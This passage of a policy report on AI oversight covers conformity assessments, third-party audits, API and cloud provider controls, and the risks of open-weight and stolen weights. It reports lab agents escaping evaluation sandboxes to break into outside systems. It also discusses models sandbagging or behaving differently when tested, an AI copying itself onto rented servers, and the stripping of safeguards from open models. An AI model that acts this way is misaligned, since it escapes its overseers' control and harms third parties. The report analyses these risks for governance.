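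The EU's AI Act also relies on providers declaring changes in advance. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that a "substantial modification" turns a high-risk system into a new one that needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *Update Opacity* (2026) states that for systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented don't count as substantial.

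Similarly, the FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, can approve a plan for future changes along with the device. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that retraining then needs no new submission if it follows the approved procedure and passes the agreed tests.

Both arrangements let companies make routine improvements without long delays, but they depend on how specific the plan is. An auditor can check a plan such as "We will retrain on new medical records, and fewer than 1% of decisions outside medicine will change", whereas "We will retrain the model to improve performance" could cover almost anything.

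Someone also has to show that an approval still holds after a model changes. Under DO-330, an aviation standard for the tools used to produce aircraft software, the applicant must show this or the approval lapses. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) recommends the same default for AI, where documents generally have no expiry conditions. That seems right for high-risk uses, because the company knows what it changed and an outsider may not. For a low-risk chatbot that changes weekly, it would create a lot of paperwork for little benefit.

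### What existing rules cover

Most existing rules cover either a system with a particular purpose or a company's processes. Few require an outsider to examine the deployed model itself.

| Rule or standard | What it covers | Who examines it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system and its intended purpose | Usually the provider | December 2027 at the earliest |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A model and how its provider manages the risks | The provider, sometimes with outside assessors; the European Commission can investigate | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
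| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | Voluntary, published in 2023 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers' handling of catastrophic risk | An independent auditor | Every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | A company's safety controls | An auditor that the company hires | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |

#### The European Union

The AI Act treats systems for purposes such as recruitment, credit scoring and education as high-risk. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets requirements on accuracy, data, human oversight and security. Article 43 lets most providers do this assessment themselves, with outside bodies involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already need independent approval.

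*One Checkpoint, Many Runs* reports that a 2026 amendment changed the timetable, so the duties to test accuracy and disclose it to users now apply from December 2027 at the earliest. It also describes a rule that matters for open-weight models. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider and takes over the duties, and the original provider must then warn the new provider of known limitations where relevant.

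Duties on general-purpose models apply to the developer whatever customers do with the model. A recruitment tool built on a general-purpose model therefore needs its own conformity assessment, even if the model's developer has met all its duties. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models requires independent outside assessors under certain conditions, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), but there is little agreement on what these assessments should include or how companies should respond to them.

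#### Voluntary certificates

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certification body checks that the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. Certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. An audit can expose a company with no real process for handling risk, but the certificate doesn't cover whether any particular model is safe or accurate.

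AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, covers the deployed system more closely because it includes technical tests that auditors repeat every quarter. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new service that combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, a common audit of a company's security controls. A three-month gap between tests is far better than a three-year one, but it is still long for a product that changes every week.

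#### American states and Congress

Several states have passed laws on independent verification organisations, which would carry out such assessments. Kalkar and colleagues list four from 2026. Only Illinois requires audits, through SB 315. California's SB 813 lets organisations earn an official designation by showing expertise and independence, but companies don't have to use a designated organisation. A companion law requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029. Connecticut started a pilot with up to five organisations, and Virginia ordered a study.

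The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an assessment of catastrophic risks every six months. Like the Illinois law, it applies to frontier developers, so neither would cover a small company that uses an ordinary model to screen job applicants.

#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a two-page accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of oversight. Each company sets up controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks the controls, and an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes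 any problems.

The accord is voluntary and originally had no deadlines. In early December, the White House published some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

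The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The deadline for hiring them is a month before the deadline for the standards, so the first auditors may have to agree on the scope of their work without knowing which standards they will apply.

The accord's biggest weakness is that each company designs the controls its auditor will check. A company could set a lenient limit on what its models may do, enforce it perfectly and get a favourable report. Desai adds that the accord doesn't define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. Two companies could both keep their promise, one with a two-week document review and the other by giving its auditor deep access for a year.

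### Models that never leave the laboratory

An audit that covers only models with customers would miss models used only inside a laboratory, which can also cause harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in a test. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

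An audit of a public chatbot would probably miss such risks. Internal agents may use newer weights and have wider permissions, fewer filters and larger inference budgets than the public product. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, so an audit limited to its services would leave out about half of its compute use.

The law covers internal use unevenly. Ansari cites research finding that the EU's AI Act applies to internally deployed systems with only narrow exceptions, but notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to apply its duties to them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But its incident-reporting rule did not cover the Hugging Face break-in because, as Goyal and colleagues explain, the rule is limited to incidents involving death,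 injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

The White House accord applies to training as well as deployment, and its controls should stop models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways. An auditor could therefore examine how a company contains a model under development. It's less clear whether a finished model that only staff use counts as deployed.

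An auditor can examine the conditions in which all of a laboratory's research models run, instead of certifying each model. It can check whether test environments are cut off from the internet, which credentials agents receive, who watches the logs and how quickly staff can stop a run. These conditions change more slowly than the weights. A laboratory could reasonably object to certifying each model, on the grounds that its research models change every day and certification would stop its work. A model would still need to be tested before the laboratory gave it substantially more freedom, such as permission to change its own training code.

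The auditor also needs to know which models exist. At AAL-1 it mostly has to trust the company's list. At AAL-3 it could compare the list with complete records of chip use, although in a large data centre even 1% of chip time left unexplained is enough for a lot of inference. Audits of internal use therefore require deeper access than audits of a public product, but companies most want to keep their internal models secret.

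### How much confidence a good result deserves

#### Rare failures

Tests can miss failures that are rare per request but frequent across a large service. As with the random checks described earlier, 3,000 tests without a failure only show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. A service with 100 million requests a day could still fail 100,000 times a day. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, the auditor needs about 3 million tests without a failure.

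Generating that many answers would cost only about $1,300, at 1,000 tokens each and the earlier price of 44 cents per million tokens. Judging them is harder, because a person spending one minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours. The auditor therefore has to use software, which will make mistakes of its own.

A bigger difficulty is that attackers search for the one phrasing that works, so a model's answers to millions of ordinary questions are poor evidence about what they will find. Auditors can also use red-teaming, in which experts deliberately attack the system, and continue monitoring after release. Neither can prove that no failure remains. A certificate should therefore state what the auditor tested, how many times and with what result, and avoid words like "safe".

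#### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it can tell that it's being tested. It may also hide an ability, which evaluators call sandbagging. In either case, more tests of the same kind don't help.

An auditor with access to a model's internals can look for signs of deception in them, but the methods are unreliable. In Goyal and colleagues' experiments, more access did not always improve detection when the lies were of a kind the auditor network hadn't seen in training. Petrie and colleagues describe making evaluations robust against models trained to underperform as a very difficult open problem.

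Logs of real use are probably the best complement to tests, because they record what the model did for customers. If it refuses 99% of dangerous requests in tests but only 90% of similar requests in the logs, the auditor has found an important discrepancy, whatever the cause. Logs are more useful for finding bad behaviour than hidden abilities, which may never appear in them. Auditing logs also requires rules to protect users' privacy.

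#### Auditors who need their clients

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), the audited company pays for most third-party audits of algorithms. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) reviewed work on auditing AI systems with several connected parts and found that most of the audits had no independent outside auditor.

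Financial auditing has the same problem. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the United States created a public board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, along with waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and laboratories. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay below those thresholds. A firm that audited all six signatories of the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other clients, would get 17% of its income from each.

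*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists stronger remedies, including a shared fund to pay for audits, a regulator that assigns auditors in rotation, and a legal right to publish critical findings. Assigning the auditors may matter most, because a company could then not reward a favourable report with another contract, even if it still paid for the audit.

Auditors that use AI to do their work face another kind of dependence. If the auditor's model and the audited model have the same origin, they may have the same blind spots. Suppose they miss a given kind of fault with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ. Then:

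Chance that both miss it = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models used in an audit each miss 10% of faults independently, both miss the same 1% of faults. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, that share rises to 5.5%. An audit firm can reduce the risk of shared misses by using models from several developers and having people check a sample of the results.

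## What can cloud and API providers enforce, and what lies beyond them?

A company that serves a model through an API can check who is asking, refuse a request, limit how much an account uses, keep records and close the account. A company that only rents out accelerators can identify its customer, count chip-hours and switch the machines off, but it usually can't see what the customer's model is doing. Neither has any control over someone who runs downloaded weights on a private server.

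### One request, from account to answer

A software firm might ask an AI agent to find security flaws in the firm's own program, and a criminal trying to break into that program might send an almost identical request. The provider can act on either request at several points.

The firm first needs an account, and for the strongest models it may have to show who is behind the account. OpenAI has required this from organisations using its advanced models through the API since April 2025, according to 新智元's *什么！ChatGPT也要刷脸实名认证了？* ("What! ChatGPT wants a face scan too?"). It accepts only physical government documents, and each document can be used to verify only one organisation every 90 days, so someone who wants 100 verified accounts at once needs 100 documents.

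Anthropic added identity checks in 2026. A spokesperson said they apply to a small subset of users whose accounts the company has flagged but not banned, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). But according to Anthropic's help page, *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may also ask users for identification when they open certain capabilities or during routine checks.

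The provider can also refuse a firm because of where it is or who owns it. Anthropic bars customers in regions it doesn't support. A policy update in force since 12 November 2026 makes clear that this includes companies that people or organisations in those regions control or mostly own (EconoTimes, *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access*, 2026). Ownership is harder to disguise than location, since anyone can route traffic through another country, but a customer can lie about both. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the US House's committee on China, cites federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models.

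Providers also limit how quickly each customer can use a model. Anthropic's Tier 1 allows 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, while Tier 4 allows 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens, according to Ansari, who collected the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon in May 2026. Even Tier 1 lets a customer send 43 million input tokens a day. Rate limits slow a company that wants millions of answers to train a rival model, but they hardly affect a person with one dangerous question.

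Filters can then block the prompt before the model reads it or the answer before it leaves. The four providers in Ansari's survey do this quite differently:

- Amazon sells filtering as an extra layer that the customer configures.
- Anthropic enforces its own usage policy on its servers.
- OpenAI offers a free moderation service that the customer's software has to call separately.
- Google lets customers adjust the thresholds for four kinds of harmful content, but not its filters for child sexual abuse material and personal data.

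A law that required "output filtering" without specifying which kind could mean a control the provider always applies or one the customer may never switch on. Sometimes two companies' controls apply to the same request. When Google hosts Anthropic's models, for example, it runs its own classifier for child abuse images on top of Anthropic's filters.

When a model requests to run code or open a file, the software around it allows or blocks the request. The provider can restrict which tools the model calls and with what inputs, and can run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage from mistakes. Ansari found that only OpenAI clearly offered a sandbox in its own service. The other providers mostly gave customers guidance on building one, so the Singapore firm might have to contain its agent itself.

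Finally, the provider keeps a record and can act on it later. OpenAI stores its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. Anthropic's policy escalates from slowing an account down to suspending it and then terminating it.

A provider can learn a lot about a request from these controls but little about its purpose. For example, it can see that an agent is attacking a program but not who owns the program. It could make the identity check more useful by asking for proof of ownership, or by offering its most capable hacking models only to customers who have given such proof.

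These controls work best when the provider knows who wrote the request. Often the provider's customer is a gateway that passes on requests from thousands of others. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required such services to get its approval, meet its safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. But an app that uses a model only for its own features doesn't need this approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). OpenAI may therefore know who made a shopping assistant without knowing who is chatting with it.

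### A provider that only rents out machines

The Singapore firm could instead rent a server with eight GPUs, download an open-weight model and run the agent there. The company that owns the server would see far less. The right-hand column of this table follows *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), which covers providers that rent out hardware but not services that offer ready-made models.

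| | Provider that serves the model | Provider that rents out GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Can check | Can check |
| How much computation the customer uses | Knows the tokens in each request | Knows chip-hours and can estimate operations |
| Whether the work is training or inference | Knows | Can probably tell for very large workloads |
| Which model is running | Knows | Can't tell without looking at the customer's code or data |
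| What users ask and what the model answers | Can read | Can't tell without looking at the customer's data |
| The least it can stop | One answer | Usually a whole machine or account |

Cloud providers' limited view of what customers run is partly a choice. A provider with full control of an ordinary server could often inspect it, but customers rent servers on the understanding that the provider won't. The power and network readings discussed earlier don't show what a customer is using a model for.

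A cloud provider can still respond when someone else notices a problem. If a bank traces an attack to a rented server, the provider can suspend the customer's account and give investigators its records. Heim and colleagues rate account suspension as highly feasible and consider record keeping useful for finding out who was responsible after an incident. Both measures come after the harm has started, whereas a filter can sometimes prevent it.

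### Why governments might want providers as intermediaries

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes requiring companies that rent out large amounts of AI compute to verify big customers, keep records, and report customers who match the government's description of a high risk. Banks already have similar duties to verify their customers and report suspicious transactions.

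The best argument for controlling compute through cloud providers is that they sell computing time, so they can cut off a customer at any moment. An exporter can't take a chip back and usually has no say over who uses it next. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) recommended using this flexibility to restrict particular organisations instead of whole countries. The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips is less targeted, since it covers Chinese companies as a group.

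Egan and Heim also considered the possibility that an AI system trying to copy itself might rent servers to run on. Requiring a real legal entity behind each account would make this harder, though a capable system might use a stolen identity or pay a person to sign up.

The scheme would concentrate on customers above a compute threshold, so a customer could evade it by splitting work among several providers. Heim and Egan suggest private set intersection, a method that lets two providers find the customers they share without showing each other the rest of their lists. In one version, each provider scrambles its customers' names with a secret key, and the other provider scrambles the result again with its own key. The order of scrambling makes no difference, so a customer on both lists ends up as the same string, while the other strings reveal nothing useful. This would catch a company that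 rents from both providers under its own name, but not one that uses a different shell company at each.

### From a few large customers to millions of small requests

Egan and Heim designed their scheme for training and explicitly excluded inference. A customer planning a very large training run spends tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a few days of paperwork add almost nothing to the cost. Few customers train at this scale, and compute use is a reasonable first sign of who deserves attention.

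The amount of compute a customer uses for inference is a poor indicator of danger. A 1,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes about 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, so a customer would need almost 4 trillion such answers to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, the training threshold that Heim and Egan supported as a starting point. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because a popular homework app would still use more compute than one person planning an attack. Providers have to look at customers' behaviour instead, which takes much more work and leads to many more mistakes.

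If a service handles 100 million requests a day and one in a million is seriously dangerous, it receives 100 dangerous requests a day. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise 90 correct alarms a day and about 100,000 false ones. If a person spent one minute on each alarm, the provider would need more than 200 full-time reviewers, and fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

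Counting alarms by account makes this more manageable. An ordinary customer who sends 1,000 requests would set off the filter about once, so a customer who sets it off 50 times stands out. Some of those customers will be nurses or security researchers whose normal work resembles misuse. An attacker can avoid standing out by spreading requests over many accounts, or by dividing a plan into questions that look harmless separately. Identity checks make it harder to use many accounts, but they don't help against divided plans if the attacker uses several providers that don't share information.

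Ansari is somewhat encouraged by anti-money-laundering rules, which show that intermediaries can check customers on a very large scale. Those rules developed over about thirty years and now cover more than 200 jurisdictions, and regulators adjust their reporting thresholds as they learn. Ansari also notes that nobody has worked out how identity checks designed for large, long-running jobs should operate when software generates most of the requests. International cooperation seems at least as hard, since a customer rejected by one country's providers can send the same prompt to another country's model seconds later.

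### How well the controls hold up

Ansari's *Beyond Training* sorts the available controls into 20 mechanisms. Six monitor inference, for example by counting tokens. Seven verify what the monitoring shows, and seven enforce rules, for example through filters and suspension. For 15 of the 20, a major provider already runs a commercial system that could serve as a foundation.

Providers count tokens for billing, but a regulator who wanted to rely on the counts would still need rules on accuracy, access and tampering. The other five mechanisms are further from ready. Ansari expects two of them, attestation at the API and logs of which experts a mixture-of-experts model uses, to take two or three years. Zero-knowledge proofs and a signed certificate for every output still need research, and energy metering for each request is speculative.

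Ansari then rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary: developers, deployers, users and fine-tuners, each with low, medium or high capability. High capability means roughly the resources of a state. The table shows how many of the 20 mechanisms Ansari considers adequate against users and deployers.

| Adversary's capability | Against a user | Against a deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
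| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High | 3 | 0 |

Across all 12 adversaries, a mechanism applies in 154 combinations, and Ansari rates 38 of them, about a quarter, as adequate. Providers built most of these controls to stop their own customers from misusing a service, so the controls do little when the adversary runs the service.

Ansari rates 17 mechanisms as inadequate against a state that runs its own servers, and three as partial: attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits. Even "partial" seems generous. Ansari reasons that a deployer must cross a platform's boundary to reach commercial scale, but a military intelligence agency doesn't need a commercial platform, and signed tool calls help only if someone refuses unsigned ones. Ansari also rates evaluation reports as adequate against every fine-tuner, but flags that rating for reconsideration because a fine-tuner can skip the evaluation or submit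 results from another model.

Another limit is that Ansari assigned all the ratings alone, choosing the more pessimistic option when in doubt. Nobody checked the adversary ratings, but a second person independently checked seven of the 20 readiness ratings. That person agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic on the other two, signed tool calls and reading a model's written reasoning. Using the second person's ratings for those two would lower the number of mechanisms counted as ready from 15 to 13. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.74. It falls to 0.53 if a near miss counts as a full disagreement, but neither figure means much with only seven items.

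The evidence about providers comes from keyword searches of their documentation, including a single Amazon guide of about 4,800 pages, and it is already going out of date. OpenAI's Evals platform, which contributed to the rating for evaluation reports, was due to close on 30 November 2026. The exact counts could easily change, but the table's decline from left to right and top to bottom probably wouldn't, because it follows from who controls the machines.

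Ansari also judged that ten mechanisms could serve as a main lever for cloud platforms and marketplaces, seven for national regulators, five for international agreements and one for voluntary industry commitments. This supports the case for intermediaries, since a platform can apply a rule to all the traffic that passes through it. But relying on them would give private companies a lot of power over who may use AI and for what.

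### The privacy objection

People ask chatbots about their illnesses, divorces and employers' secrets, so a filter that scans every prompt also scans this sensitive information. Ansari considers such scanning legally closer to surveillance of communications than to financial reporting. It is unresolved whether privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR would permit monitoring detailed enough for effective enforcement.

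Heim and Egan argued that controls at the provider needn't sacrifice privacy, because providers already measure each customer's compute for billing. Their argument is reasonable for total compute use, but it doesn't apply to inference, where the useful information is mostly in the text of prompts and outputs.

Identity checks also raise privacy concerns because they collect passport scans and facial measurements. According to SC Media, users have criticised the data-retention policies of Persona, the company that performs Anthropic's checks. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is. One person quoted by 新智元 would rather switch to a local model. If many people feel that way, strict checks could leave providers monitoring a smaller share of all inference, and some of those who leave will be people who value their privacy.

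The simplest remedy is to collect or reveal less. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers give regulators general usage figures on request but keep detailed records confidential unless enforcement or a court case requires them. They would accept spot checks for less risky activities and reserve continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

Providers can also delete records sooner. OpenAI lets some customers opt out of having their content retained. Without those records, a filter can still block a dangerous request when it arrives, but nobody can later reconstruct a plan that someone developed over three weeks. Google instead logs prompts and answers for 60 days for certain powerful models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos, regardless of the developer's usual practice. This distinction seems sensible, because keeping records longer is easier to justify for a model that can write working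 attack code than for a less capable one.

A more ambitious design would run the filter inside a trusted execution environment, the protected part of a processor described earlier:

1. The user's software checks a signed statement of which model and filter the environment has loaded.
2. It encrypts the prompt so that only the protected environment can read it.
3. The model and filter run inside, and the answer returns encrypted.
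4. The provider learns the number of tokens and whether the filter raised an alarm, but not what anyone wrote.

The necessary hardware exists, but none of the four providers in Ansari's survey offered this through its model API. Better hardware also won't remove the need for human review, because most alarms are false and a person can't correct a false alarm without reading the conversation. The environment could release only the conversations that set off the filter, but users' privacy would then depend on what the filter looks for and who may change it. Users could at least detect a change to the filter, because the signed statement would no longer match.

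### Models without a provider

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run it with no account, rate limit, or outside filter, and with no log unless they keep one. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests, and anyone who has the weights can remove that tendency with further training.

Controls outside the model's weights, such as a separate filter or a locked-down sandbox, keep working even if someone has altered the model, provided that person doesn't also run the service. A cloud company that offers an open-weight model through an API can therefore apply the same identity checks and filters as it would to a closed model. But customers can avoid these controls by taking the same weights elsewhere.

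#### What American companies do with Chinese models

The joint House report of 20 November 2026 shows that this kind of deployment has become ordinary. The committees spent seven months examining American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Airbnb told them it runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The models handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of its models, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

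Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so spending records are a poor measure of how widely American firms use these models. Records of computing power wouldn't be much better. Airbnb's 80,000 exchanges a day would total 80 million output tokens if each took 1,000. At the speed SemiAnalysis measured for DeepSeek-R1, that is the output of between one and two H100s. The summaries and busy hours would require more, but not enough to stand out in a data centre.

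The chairmen of the two committees compare the situation to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion replacing. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a mast because a company can download it once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. But Airbnb's copies of Qwen run on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China. A developer also can't remotely switch off a copy that it doesn't operate.

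While the inquiry was under way, Chinese industry experts called it a politically motivated attempt to slow the adoption of Chinese models, and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers (Global Times, *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*, 2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but the point about costs is plausible, since the chairmen themselves say that American developers don't yet offer a downloadable alternative with the same combination of price, performance and flexibility.

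#### Dependence and misuse

The House report combines two problems that need different remedies. Legitimate companies may come to depend on models with foreign influences or hidden faults, and criminals and hostile states can use the same model files as weapons.

The report's main example of misuse is an open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. In September 2026, an American developer found that the model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees estimate that removing the Zhipu model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in compute. They also cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool, powered by a DeepSeek model, to breach several large South Korean banks and other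 financial institutions in late September and early October.

These cases show how quickly keeping a model behind an API can lose much of its effect. The restriction on Mythos Preview worked until someone published a similar model about five months later, and smaller models that fit on a single gaming GPU may follow within about a year. The cases don't show that closed models are safe or that the South Korean attacks would have failed without AI.

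#### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use them as freely as someone who downloads an open model, because the developer's filters, logs and identity checks are on its own servers. The developer can change its passwords and fix the security flaw, but it can't recall the copy.

Theft of a model's weights is somewhat easier to deal with than an open release, at least at first, because only one group has the weights and it has reasons to keep quiet about them. The group also needs suitable hardware. If it rents that hardware, the provider could in principle compare the files on its servers with the stolen model's fingerprint, but this would mean inspecting customers' data, which providers normally avoid. A state could avoid this check by using its own data centre. If the thief publishes the weights, the situation soon becomes the same as after an open release.

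Prevention therefore matters far more than anything a provider can do afterwards. In 2024, Heim and colleagues judged that many cloud providers' security, combined with good customer practice, would probably stop opportunistic attackers but not well-resourced, persistent experts. The weights have since become more valuable.

### What can still be done

#### Before release

The decision to publish a model's weights is the last one a developer makes that affects every future user. Before publishing, the developer can test the model with its safeguards removed and withhold the weights if it is too dangerous. It can also delay publication by a few months, which is useful if software makers spend that time using the model to find and repair flaws in their own products.

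Each government can bind only some developers. An American rule wouldn't have stopped Zhipu, which has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List of organisations subject to export restrictions. According to the House report, Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. If it did, the supply of powerful open weights could shrink considerably, for reasons that have little to do with American policy.

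#### Hosting sites

Most users download model weights from a few sites, the best known of which is Hugging Face. These sites can ask users to log in, refuse to host a model, or take down versions altered to remove safeguards. These measures deter casual users and make dangerous versions harder to find. They can't affect copies that people have already downloaded, and people can still share the files through file-sharing networks. Removal is most useful in the first hours after someone posts a stolen or altered model, so sites would need to agree in advance whose warnings to act on.

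#### Procurement rules

The House report makes 12 recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, evaluating such models systematically, and creating an American open-weight programme (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The committees also want an "AI bill of materials" that would list the models inside a product.

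Such rules are suited to addressing dependence. A company that wants a federal contract has a strong reason to declare which models it uses, and a list would help it find every affected product when someone discovers a fault in a model. A supplier could still leave out a renamed model, knowingly or not. The rules do almost nothing about misuse, because hackers won't submit a bill of materials.

#### Liability

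Courts can make companies pay for the harm their systems cause, even when the companies run the models without a cloud or API provider. This liability gives a firm like Airbnb a reason to test its copy of Qwen and add its own filters, but it has little effect on an anonymous criminal, who is already breaking the law.

It's much less clear whether the developer should pay when a stranger removes the safeguards and causes harm. Full liability would probably end most open releases, including many harmless ones, but without any liability a developer could publish a model it knew to be dangerous and leave others to bear the harm. A reasonable middle course would make developers liable if they skipped tests that a careful developer would have run, or ignored the results. A court would need records to decide this. However, Ansari notes that aviation investigators learn more from accidents because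 the rules separate reporting an incident from being blamed for it. If a liability rule punished developers for every honest report, they would soon report less.

#### At the point of harm

An attacker usually needs more than a model's answer. A hacker needs a flaw that the victim hasn't repaired, and someone who wants to make a pathogen may need a laboratory to synthesise DNA. The victim can repair the flaw, and the laboratory can screen the order. These defences work equally well whether the attacker uses a hosted, downloaded or stolen model, or no AI at all.

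The drawback of these defences is that so many organisations have to maintain them. A filter at one large API covers every customer, whereas each hospital, water company and small bank has to update its own software, and those with the least money will be the slowest. Open weights can help too. A hospital that can't send patient data to an outside company could run a downloaded model on its own server to look for flaws, but it would have to repair them before somebody else found them with the same model.

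## When do hardware controls work better, and when do deployment controls?

Hardware controls are better at limiting how much AI a country or a large company can run, while deployment controls are better at limiting what a model does for a particular user, but only if whoever runs the model applies them. Neither does much about a small model on a private laptop. Hardware controls here include a cloud provider's power to refuse a customer or switch off a rented machine, because that power comes from owning the chips.

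### Could rules on deployment be enough?

In most industries, governments regulate the products that companies sell and how people use them, and hold manufacturers liable for harm. Sastry and colleagues asked whether this approach could also work for AI, so that governments wouldn't need to control how companies develop models. They doubted that it could, for two reasons.

Authorities can't find every deployment, because running one copy of a model takes little compute and people can share or steal the weights. Criminals and hostile states are the hardest deployers to monitor, and legal penalties also deter them the least.

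Second, a small deployment can cause great harm. Someone with a single copy of a model could design a pathogen and share the design. A model could also do damage while only its developer was using it. This was speculative in 2024, but the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were running in a test and had no customers. A regulator that concentrated on the most widely used models and on sensitive places such as power stations could miss such cases.

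These are good reasons to control development as well, but not necessarily through compute. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences at 10²³, a thousandth of its general threshold, because such models might help design weapons. Changing a finished model can take even less compute. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

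In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) argues that the compute thresholds governments had adopted were likely to fail, because the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". For example, the language model Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with less than 5% as many parameters. The comparison somewhat overstates the case, because training compute also depends on how much text a model trains on. Hooker recommends thresholds that adjust to each year's models, and a risk index that combines several measures instead of compute alone.

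*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but argues that it may be the only workable one until governments can evaluate risks well. It adds that the harm from a mistake depends on the rule. If crossing a threshold only means registering a model, an error causes some extra paperwork, but a rule that restricts deployment needs a much better measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) also treats compute thresholds as one tool among many, to be supplemented by capability tests.

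Hooker's criticism applies much more to thresholds than to controls on chip supply. Regulators who set a threshold use compute to guess which models are dangerous. An export control can work without that guess, because a company with a tenth of the chips can run about a tenth as many copies of its model, whatever the model can do.

Ord is more doubtful about controlling supply, and expects identity checks, data-centre monitoring and chip export controls to become less effective at controlling the spread of AI as more providers offer inference. But Ord also argues that heavier inference makes stolen weights less valuable for large-scale use, because the thief still has to pay for the computation, and this makes chips more important. Both effects are plausible, and which one matters more depends on the user. Someone with a few important tasks can find the compute somewhere, but Moonshot's trouble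 with overseas chips suggests that a company with millions of customers can't.

Many governments have no frontier training to control. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, recorded which GPUs six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered in each country in October 2023. They divided the world into three groups:

- *Compute North:* 17 countries and territories had A100s or H100s, the chips best suited to training. They could, for example, require an audit before a training run starts.
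- *Compute South:* 13 had only older V100s, which are more useful for inference. They could decide which systems may run on local machines but had less influence over how developers build them.
- *Compute Desert:* All the others had no GPUs from these companies, so they depended on systems that ran under another country's laws.

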